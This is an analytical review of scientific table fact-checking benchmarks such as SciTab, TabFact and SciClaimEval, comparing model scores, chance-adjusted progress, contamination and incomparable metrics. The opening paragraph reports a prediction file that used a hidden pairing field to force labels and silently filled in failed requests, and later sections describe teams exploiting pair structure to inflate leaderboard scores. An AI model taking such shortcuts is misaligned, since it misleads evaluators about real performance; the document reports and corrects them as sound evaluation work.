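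The team's first result for Claude Fable 5 was a pair accuracy of 99.4% (350 of 352 pairs), which the researchers found implausible. They discovered that their prediction file had used the hidden pairing field to force opposite labels within each pair. It had also silently assigned a low-confidence label whenever a request to the model failed. The corrected score for separate judgements was 74.4%.

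The organisers also supplied the source papers, which can raise or lower accuracy. A paper's text describes the original evidence, so it may confirm a claim that the edited table refutes. When Bao and colleagues added passages from the paper for claims that needed context, pair accuracy on those claims fell from 92.2% to 84.3%. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether the passage and the image agreed. In one case this check exposed an edit, because the image showed 80.52% where the paper gave 85.52%, but overall it raised pair accuracy only from 93.5% to 93.6%.

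### What a score of 98 measures

Ho and colleagues ranked the teams in the main subtask by pair accuracy. The table shows the top ten, and its second column shows which ones they identified as using the pairs.

| Team | Used pairs | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy squared (%) | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTrue | Yes | 98.0 | 96.0 | 98.1 |
| Bonn-Juelich | Yes | 97.2 | 94.5 | 98.1 |
| Black Socks | Yes | 93.8 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
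| Pro²Crast | Yes | 87.2 | 76.0 | 86.8 |
| Southampton | Yes | 85.9 | 73.8 | 85.9 |
| Denso IT Laboratory | Yes | 74.1 | 54.9 | 75.9 |
| TakasuLab | No | 86.5 | 74.8 | 73.8 |
| SEBIS TUM | No | 72.7 | 52.9 | 72.9 |
| VerifyAI | No | 85.3 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| ProvideQ | Yes | 84.9 | 72.1 | 71.1 |

The top six teams all used the pairs. The best system that judged each example separately, from TakasuLab, finished 24.3 points behind the leaders. Using the pairs also put Denso IT Laboratory above TakasuLab, although it labelled only 74.1% of the examples correctly and TakasuLab labelled 86.5% correctly. A system that always gives the two versions opposite labels gets either both right or both wrong, so its pair accuracy is about as high as its accuracy on single examples.

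SEBIS TUM's scores have the same pattern, although the organisers did not list it as using the pairs. After the organisers removed some faulty examples, the test set had 432 pairs. SEBIS TUM's scores imply that it reversed both labels in at least 88 of these pairs, compared with about 32 if its errors were independent, so its system probably also assigned opposite labels within pairs. ProvideQ's scores, by contrast, look like those of a system that judged each version separately.

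A score near 98 therefore measures how well a system picks the better-supported of two versions when it knows that exactly one is right, which is the second subtask in another form. On the validation examples, Claude Fable 5 scored 97.7% when shown both versions together, close to its 95.7% with matching and far above its 74.4% without it.

Matching also raises the chance level from 25% to 50%. If a perfect score replaces the missing human score, Claude Fable 5's chance-adjusted score is (74.4 − 25) / 75 = 0.66 for separate judgements and (95.7 − 50) / 50 = 0.91 for matched ones. Most of the improvement remains after adjusting for chance.

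The models are probably closer to people than Ho and colleagues suggest when they conclude from the lower scores that the task is "far from solved". They give no human pair accuracy, but if people's errors were independent, the human macro-F1 scores of 87.9 and 89.6 would correspond to a pair accuracy of about 77% to 80%, only a few points above Claude Fable 5's. The Bonn-Juelich team reached 82.7% on the validation set without pair information, although its competition entries included some human review.

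### Should competitions allow matching?

The rules did not forbid matching. Bao and colleagues argue that their method was legitimate because it used only the visible claim text and the published fact that each pair has one Supported and one Refuted claim. The organisers call the visible pairing a shortcoming of their design.

*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) also makes a scientific argument for comparing versions, using Winoground, a test with groups of two images and two captions that use the same words in different orders. Under the usual scoring, a model passes a group only if each correct image and caption match better than either does with the wrong partner, which happens one time in six with random scores. Zhu and colleagues instead add up the match scores for each way of pairing the images with the captions and check whether the correct pairing has the higher total,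 which happens half the time with random scores.

GPT-4.1's score rose from 69.75% to 91.38% under the second method, and the gain is too large for the higher chance level to explain. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the usual score underestimates what models can do. They also say GPT-4.1 surpasses the human score of 85.5%, but people were scored by the stricter method, so the comparison favours the model.

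The argument partly applies to SciClaimEval. A model that gives the original table a score of 0.9 and the edited one 0.7 ranks them correctly, and its only problem may be a poor cut-off. But a reviewer has only one version of the table, and so needs a correct cut-off to decide whether to query a claim. A method that depends on knowing that exactly one of two tables supports the claim can't provide that cut-off.

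Matching also makes it hard to compare systems on a leaderboard. *SciLens* describes a system that deliberately ignores the other member of each pair. It raised the validation pair accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B from 54.8% to 63.1%. This is a real improvement in single judgements, but it would rank far below a score of 93.5%.

The organisers plan to remove pair information from the next competition. Renaming the examples would not be enough, because the repeated claims would still reveal the pairs. The organisers could run each team's program on one example at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, and regroup the pairs only for scoring. This would keep pair accuracy while preventing systems from using the pairs. Comparisons between versions could stay in the second subtask, where every team receives both versions.

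### Asking which cells settle the claim

For each claim in SciTabAlign, Ho and colleagues marked a cell rationale, the smallest set of cells needed to judge the claim. For "C beats A by 5.8 points out of domain", these are the cells containing 69.8 and 64.0. A model has to give the row and column number of each cell, and F1 measures how well its list matches the annotator's. If it lists all six numbers in the parser table, its recall is 1 but its precision is 2/6, so F1 is 0.5. If it lists only the 69.8, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67.

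Ho and colleagues tested five language models on both tasks. The table shows their scores with chain-of-thought prompting.

| | Labels (macro-F1) | Cells (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (100 claims) | 88.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.5 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 22.6 |
| Second human annotator | – | 78.0 |

GPT-4o never selected exactly the same cells as the annotator. Even when the researchers accepted any list of cells with an F1 of at least 50, GPT-4o got both the label and the cells right for only 30% of the claims. The researchers take such results as a sign that the models' correct labels do not come from faithful reasoning.

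The wording of the claims is only a weak cue, so GPT-4o could hardly have labelled 88% of them correctly without using the right numbers, unless it had memorized the papers. It may have read the correct cells and then miscounted the rows or listed extra cells. The format matters a good deal, since Qwen2.5-72B's cell score rose from 32.8 to 50.8 when it had worked examples and wrote out its reasoning. Low cell scores therefore show that models are poor at reporting a minimal set of cells, but they don't show that the models failed to use those cells.

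Some claims also have more than one correct set of cells. "C has the lowest accuracy in domain" is false, and comparing C's 83.1 with either A's 81.2 or B's 79.5 shows this. If the annotator marked C and A and the model names C and B, the model's F1 is 0.5, although its answer is just as good. If a table has a column of averages, a reader might check a claim about averages against that column or calculate the averages from the individual scores.

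Ho and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can be valid. The human score of 78.0 already reflects some of this variation, because the second annotator could also choose a different set of cells. It is therefore a fairer target than 100, and the best model still scores 27 points below it. Some of that gap could still come from valid alternatives, because a model may choose valid cells that neither annotator chose.

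Builders could list every minimal set of cells and score the model against the closest one. They could also test whether the model's cells are sufficient by giving another reader only those cells and the claim. Ho and colleagues ran a similar test with the human-marked cells. With these cells but not the rest of the table, Llama-3.1-70B's label score rose from 75.2 to 80.1, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 83.5 to 80.6. The marked cells evidently contain most of what a model needs. If the same test were used on cells chosen by a model, any sufficient set would pass. Long lists would need a penalty, because the whole table would pass too.

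### Could models remember the answers?

A model may have trained on the public papers that SciTab's true claims come from, but the altered claims did not exist before the dataset. If the model memorized a paper, the true claim would match the memorized text and the altered one would contradict it, which could help the model label both correctly. SciTab is now public too, so newer models may have trained on the altered claims and their labels.

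In SciClaimEval, remembering a paper is more likely to hurt a model's score, because a model that relies on its memory of the claim will answer Supported for both versions of the evidence. When Bao and colleagues' three-model system gave both versions the same label, it chose Supported for 65 pairs and Refuted for 31. This is consistent with reliance on memory, but a model might also accept a plausible claim that it has never seen.

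Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) found in *Elephants Never Forget* that language models had memorised many popular tabular datasets word for word, and made better predictions on datasets they had seen in training than on newer ones. These datasets were for statistical prediction, not tables from papers.

It is harder to show that a model has not seen a table. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) finds that tests of exact recall can miss contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. For a well-known dataset of flower measurements, one model completed 182 of 250 rows and another only 5. The models could reproduce almost nothing from two other well-known datasets, although the study's own method found signs of contamination.

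No published result seems to show how much memorization raises scores on SciTab. The closest work is *GLEAN* (2026), a table reasoning study that includes SciTab and TabFact among its datasets and uses 1,000 samples to look for contamination.

*Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024) removed the tables from 500 multiple-choice questions about tables, and every model's score fell almost to chance. Memory therefore contributed little to the scores the models got with the tables. This result may not hold for newer models or for SciTab, where a model can recognise a whole sentence from a paper.

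Changing the table is a stricter test because it makes the evidence conflict with what a model may have memorized. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) uses pairs of original and altered databases to check whether models follow the values they are given or rely on facts they learned in training. SciClaimEval's pairs can serve the same purpose if models judge each version separately.

Other remedies are less certain. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025) describes a table benchmark that presents each example in 35 ways, on the theory that memorisation depends on exact wording. The paper says it still can't rule out contamination, and a model that remembers a finding could recognise it in any format. Using newer claims helps more. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of news fact-checking, found less contamination in recent claims than in an older dataset for all six models tested, but some recent claims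 were still at risk.

A direct test for SciTab would first give a model the claims without their tables. If it scored well above chance, researchers could test it the same way on new claims from papers published after its training ended, with false versions made as SciTab's were. A lower score on the new claims would suggest that the model remembered the older papers, since cues in the wording should help about equally on both sets.

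## How model scores have changed from 2020 to 2026

When TabFact appeared in 2019, the best program classified about two-thirds of the dataset's claims correctly. In 2026, GPT-4o classified more than 90% correctly on the harder part. Scores on SciTab have risen much more slowly. The table gives accuracies or F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Claims | True claims from | Evidence | Labels | Chance | Human | Best at release | Best later score |
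|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact (2019) | about 118,000 | Crowd workers | Wikipedia tables | 2 | 50 | 92.1 | 68.9, program search | 91.2, GPT-4o, Feb 2026 |
| SciFact (2020) | 1,409 | Experts | Abstracts | 3 | 33.3 | – | – | – |
| SEM-TAB-FACTS (2021) | 5,715 | Mostly crowd workers | Scientific tables | 3 | 33.3 | – | 84.5, competition winner | 90, Qwen-235B, Apr 2026 |
| SciTab, three labels (2023) | 1,225 | Papers | Scientific tables | 3 | 33.3 | 84.7 | 64.8, GPT-4 | 73, Qwen-235B, Apr 2026 |
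| SciTab, two labels (2023) | 868 | Papers | Scientific tables | 2 | 50 | 92.4 | 78.2, GPT-4 | – |
| SciTabAlign (2025) | 372 | Papers | Scientific tables | 2 | 50 | 94.0 | 88.4, GPT-4o | 88.5, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 2025 |
| SciVer (2025) | 3,000 | Experts | Text, charts, tables | 2 | 50 | 93.8 | 77.7, o4-mini | – |
| MuSciClaims (2025) | 1,515 | Papers | Figures | 3 | 33.3 | – | 72, o3 and o4-mini | – |
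| SciAtomicBench (2025) | 2,568 | GPT-4o | Tables | 2 | 50 | – | 86.0, GPT-4o | – |
| SciClaimEval, tables (2026) | 1,005 | Papers | Tables | 2 | 50 | 87.9 | 85.4, o4-mini | 87.3, Gemma-4-31B, Aug 2026 |
| SciClaimEval, figures (2026) | 659 | Papers | Figures | 2 | 50 | 89.6 | 78.1, o4-mini | 85.3, Claude Fable 5, Aug 2026 |

A dash means the table has no comparable score. Published SciFact scores, for example, usually include finding the right abstract, so they don't measure labelling alone. The SciClaimEval scores are for the validation set, and the SciVer score averages o4-mini's results on four types of claim. The newest models in the table date from mid-2026, so today's strongest models may well do better.

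### SciTab in 2023

Lu and colleagues tested 15 models on SciTab without training them on it. The table shows the macro-F1 scores of ten of these models without worked examples.

| Model | Type | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS-large | Table-specialised | 50.3 | – |
| TAPEX-large | Table-specialised | 56.1 | – |
| TAPEX-Zero-XL | Table-specialised | 49.8 | 34.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL | General, open | 52.4 | 38.1 |
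| Flan-T5-XXL | General, open | 59.6 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | General, open | 54.0 | 37.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | General, open | 63.6 | 32.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | General, open | 41.8 | 29.6 |
| InstructGPT | General, closed | 68.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4 | General, closed | 78.2 | 64.8 |

GPT-4 was the only model that scored far above chance on both versions. Lu and colleagues tested 13 of the 15 models with three labels, where guessing gives 33.3, and 11 of those 13 scored between 26.6 and 38.1.

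The open models' scores were also unstable. In the two-label setting, Vicuna-13B scored 22 points lower than the smaller Vicuna-7B. With three worked examples, Vicuna-7B fell to 50.4 and Vicuna-13B rose to 55.1. These scores probably depended more on which answer a model tended to give than on how well it read tables.

The 2023 SciTab scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Qwen3-8B, an open model about the size of Vicuna-7B, had a macro-F1 of 64.4 on a three-label test set of 429 SciTab claims, almost the same as GPT-4's score in 2023.

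### Why training on Wikipedia tables helped so little

TAPAS was first trained on millions of Wikipedia tables and their accompanying text, and TAPEX on artificial pairs of database queries and results. Lu and colleagues tested versions of both that were further trained on TabFact, but these scored no better on SciTab than general models such as Flan-T5-XXL.

One likely reason is that TabFact's tables are simpler. Chen and colleagues kept only tables with fewer than 50 rows and fewer than 10 columns, and removed those with cells that span several rows or columns. The parser table would have passed this filter, but not if a single "Accuracy" heading spanned both columns of numbers. Wikipedia tables also usually lack row headers.

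The claims in TabFact and SciTab also differ. TabFact's rules excluded vague words and claims that required outside knowledge, while nearly a quarter of the reasoning steps in SciTab draw on the caption, the article or general knowledge. Training on TabFact would therefore give a model few examples of vague wording or of claims that require outside knowledge.

Models of that generation were also sensitive to how a table was converted to text. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on TabFact with the cells simply strung together, its accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 65.1% when they turned each row into a rough sentence, such as "row one's game is 51". A model this sensitive to format could easily fail on tables laid out differently from those it trained on.

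Unclear claims are not the main explanation. When Ho and colleagues removed them from SciTab, TAPAS-large still scored only 51.6.

TAPAS and TAPEX could handle some scientific tables. On SEM-TAB-FACTS, they scored 75 and 76 respectively, according to figures that Saha and colleagues collected from earlier work. SEM-TAB-FACTS has simpler tables and claims than SciTab, and it has a training set of 4,506 crowd-sourced statements. SciTab has no training set, so the models had to apply what they had learned from Wikipedia directly.

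For *PASTA* (2022), a program generated 1.2 million sentences from 20,000 Wikipedia tables and left gaps in them for a model to fill. For the parser table, such a sentence might be "The highest value in the column Out of domain is ___." After further training on TabFact, the model came within 1.5 points of the human score on that benchmark. On three-label SciTab, however, Saha and colleagues measured its macro-F1 at only 33, the same as guessing.

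That score may understate the model's ability. TabFact has no NEI label, so the model may never have predicted NEI. If so, its macro-F1 would have been only about 55 even if it had labelled every Supported and Refuted claim correctly. A score of 33 would then mean it labelled about 60% of those claims correctly.

Later table-specialised models did better on SciTab but still transferred poorly to other fields. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, TableGPT2 reached 69.6% accuracy on the two-label version, second only to a Qwen model they had trained for the task. On claims about materials science, medicine and finance, TableGPT2 scored between 52% and 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

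### SciTab since 2023

The best score on the uncleaned three-label version has risen by about eight points in three years.

| Model | Published | Claims tested | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 1,200 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | February 2026 | 429 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | February 2026 | 429 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o, improved instructions | February 2026 | 429 | 70.5 |
| Qwen-235B | April 2026 | 1,224 | 73 |

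All the 2026 scores come from models that wrote out their reasoning. Later studies of the uncleaned two-label version have tested mostly small models, and none has reported a score above GPT-4's 78.2.

Scores on the cleaned subset, SciTabAlign, are much higher. GPT-4o scored 88.4, and Qwen2.5-72B, given four worked examples, scored 84.7. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above, because the subset has only two labels and leaves out more than half of the Supported and Refuted claims.

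*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization* examines 20 of Qwen3-32B's errors on the uncleaned set, from a setup in which the model wrote Python code, and attributes 14 of them at least partly to the dataset. Some claims were subjective or lacked detail, some needed information missing from the table, and some had wrong labels. In a setup with a database tool, the paper attributes 7 of 20 errors to the data, including badly structured tables.

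The model got between 31% and 42% of the claims wrong, depending on the setup, so the samples suggest that data problems contributed to errors on between 12% and 29% of all claims. The range is wide because the samples are small. But if the true figure is near 29%, models can't score much above 73 without learning the annotators' habits.

Other errors came from the model itself. Qwen3-32B sometimes treated a lower error rate as worse and so rejected true claims. A person who knows the field would rarely make this mistake.

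### How quickly models approached the human score

The table below gives chance-adjusted scores, which allow for the benchmarks' different levels of chance and human performance.

| Benchmark | True claims from | At release | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact | Crowd workers | 0.45 (2019) | 0.98 (2026) |
| SEM-TAB-FACTS | Mostly crowd workers | about 0.83 (2021) | about 0.92 (2026) |
| SciTab, three labels | Papers | 0.61 (2023) | 0.77 (2026) |
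| SciVer | Experts | 0.63 (2025) | – |
| SciClaimEval, tables | Papers | 0.93 (2026) | 0.98 (2026) |
| SciClaimEval, figures | Papers | 0.71 (2026) | 0.89 (2026) |

SEM-TAB-FACTS has no human score, so its figures assume a human score of 95. Wang and colleagues report the check behind this assumption, in which three of the dataset's creators labelled 102 statements and all agreed on 97. Most of the other human scores are rough, so small differences in the table mean little. TabFact's score is more reliable because it covers about 2,000 claims, but it may be higher than one person would score because Chen and colleagues took the majority vote of five workers.

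On TabFact, models were less than halfway to the human level in 2019 but reached 0.96 in 2022. On SEM-TAB-FACTS, they were already close to the human level when its competition ended. Scores on SciTab started higher than on TabFact but have risen only 0.16 in three years, so SciTab has stayed hard for models longer than the crowd-sourced datasets did.

However, models improved rapidly on TabFact partly because they could train on it. TabFact has more than 92,000 training claims, which the 2022 models used, while SciTab has only 25. A better comparison uses one model that was not trained on either dataset for the test. GPT-4o, with instructions tuned on just 100 claims from three datasets, had an adjusted score of 0.95 on TabFact and 0.72 on SciTab. SciTab was clearly harder for it, though unclear claims and wrong labels may account for some of the difference.

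SciClaimEval shows that taking claims from papers, as SciTab also does, is not enough to keep a benchmark difficult. When the dataset appeared, o4-mini was already near the human level on its tables. One reason is that o4-mini is much stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023. Another is that annotators kept only clearly supported claims, which removed much of what makes SciTab difficult. Ho and colleagues consider the table half of the dataset useful mainly for testing open models.

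### One model, seven scores

Published scores on the same dataset can differ for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. The clearest case is GPT-4o, whose scores on claims from SciTab range from 49.5 to 88.4.

| Study | Labels | Claims | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 868 | Direct answer | 49.5 (accuracy) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 868 | Chain-of-thought | 55.1 (accuracy) |
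| *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization* | 3 | 429 | Direct answer | 65.0 (accuracy) |
| *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization* | 3 | 429 | Chain-of-thought | 69.2 (accuracy) |
| *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization* | 3 | 429 | Chain-of-thought, improved instructions | 70.6 (accuracy) |
| Saha and colleagues | 2 | 868, table not given | Chain-of-thought | 71 (macro-F1) |
| Ho and colleagues | 2 | 100, cleaned | Direct answer | 88.4 (macro-F1) |

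The two lowest scores don't fit with the others, probably because of a technical fault. GPT-4o scored 71 in Saha and colleagues' test, even though the search step missed the right table for nearly a third of the claims, but 55.1 in Zhang and colleagues' test, where it had the right table every time.

The three-label result points the same way. About 29% of SciTab's claims are NEI. Even if GPT-4o recognised all of them, an accuracy of 69.2% means that it got at least 57% of the other claims right:

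(0.692 − 0.29) / 0.71 = 0.57

If GPT-4o recognised 70% of the "not enough information" (NEI) claims, which is more realistic, the figure is 69%. It should have done at least as well with only two labels to choose from. The scores of 49.5 and 55.1 are therefore weak evidence of GPT-4o's ability. The score of 88.4 is plausible but applies only to clear claims. For the uncleaned three-label dataset, the best estimate is about 70.

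Several other differences can make scores incomparable:

- **Metric.** GPT-4o's accuracy and macro-F1 on SciTab are almost the same. On MMSci, the same model had an accuracy of 88.3% and a macro-F1 of 65.8.
- **Answers outside the label set.** TabFact has two labels, but Qwen3-32B answered "not enough info" for 426 of 8,609 claims, and every one of these counted as an error. Its accuracy was 84.5% overall, and 88.9% on the claims for which it gave one of the two valid answers.
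- **Prompt.** GPT-4o got 73.2% of a sample of 400 TabFact claims right when it answered directly and 87.8% when it reasoned in writing first.
- **Reading the answer.** Lu and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 56.1 for TAPEX on two-label SciTab, while Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 40.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the lower score may include answers that a program could not read, or come from another version of the model.

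Even a single results table can combine scores that aren't comparable. Saha and colleagues list the model from *PASTA* at 84 on SEM-TAB-FACTS, the 2021 competition winner at 85 and their own system at 90. But *PASTA* reports a test set of 522 statements, exactly the number of Supported and Refuted statements in the full set of 653. The other two scores include the 131 "unknown" statements. Without those, the competition winner scored 88.7, nearly five points above the later *PASTA* model.

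### Which benchmarks still separate strong models

TabFact and SEM-TAB-FACTS are no longer difficult for large models. On SEM-TAB-FACTS, Saha and colleagues' system scored 89 with Qwen-72B and 90 with Qwen-235B, and even with Llama-8B it beat the winner of the 2021 competition. GPT-4o's best score on TabFact is within a point of the human score. Both datasets are still useful for testing small models.

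Current scores are further from the maximum on the uncleaned SciTab than on the cleaned subset, but a lead of two or three points there could come from chance or from correctly guessing what a vague claim meant. The cleaned subset avoids vague claims, but it has only 372 claims, so a score near 88 has a margin of error of about three points either way, which is too wide to rank models with similar scores.

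Strong models still score differently on SciClaimEval's figures, even when their scores on its tables are almost equal. The table below gives results from Bao and colleagues for the validation set. The first column of scores is pair accuracy when models judged each version of the evidence separately, and the second is accuracy when they chose between the two versions.

| Model | Both judged correctly (%) | Supporting version chosen (%) |
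|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 68.2 | 85.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.6 | 92.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9 | 97.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4 | 97.7 |

The error rate in choosing between versions fell from 14.8% for o4-mini to 2.3% for Claude Fable 5, but pair accuracy on separate judgements rose by only six points. The newer models' remaining errors therefore seem to come mostly from where they set the cut-off between Supported and Refuted, and people may also disagree about where it should be.

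Choosing between the two versions in a pair is now almost too easy for the best models. Judging each version separately is harder, but the top models score so closely that a test with 352 pairs can barely distinguish them.

SciVer may also still be useful, since o4-mini scored 16 points below the experts on it in 2025, though newer models may have closed much of the gap.

Some benchmarks remain difficult because a model has to search for its evidence. FinDVer, a set of claims about long financial documents, is one example. Saha and colleagues list accuracies of 75% to 76% for Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and Qwen-235B, so FinDVer hardly distinguishes between these models. The search step in their study found only about 70% of the evidence, which limits how much accuracy can improve with a model that reads the evidence better.

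Very large tables are harder still. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) tests how well systems check claims in several languages against OECD statistics. The best system got 36% right when it was given the correct tables and 20.4% when it had to find them. An older system for reasoning about tables got 6.4% and 3.9%, scores low enough to suggest that it often failed to produce a usable answer. The test also contains some faulty claims, and the best system's accuracy rose significantly when the researchers removed them.
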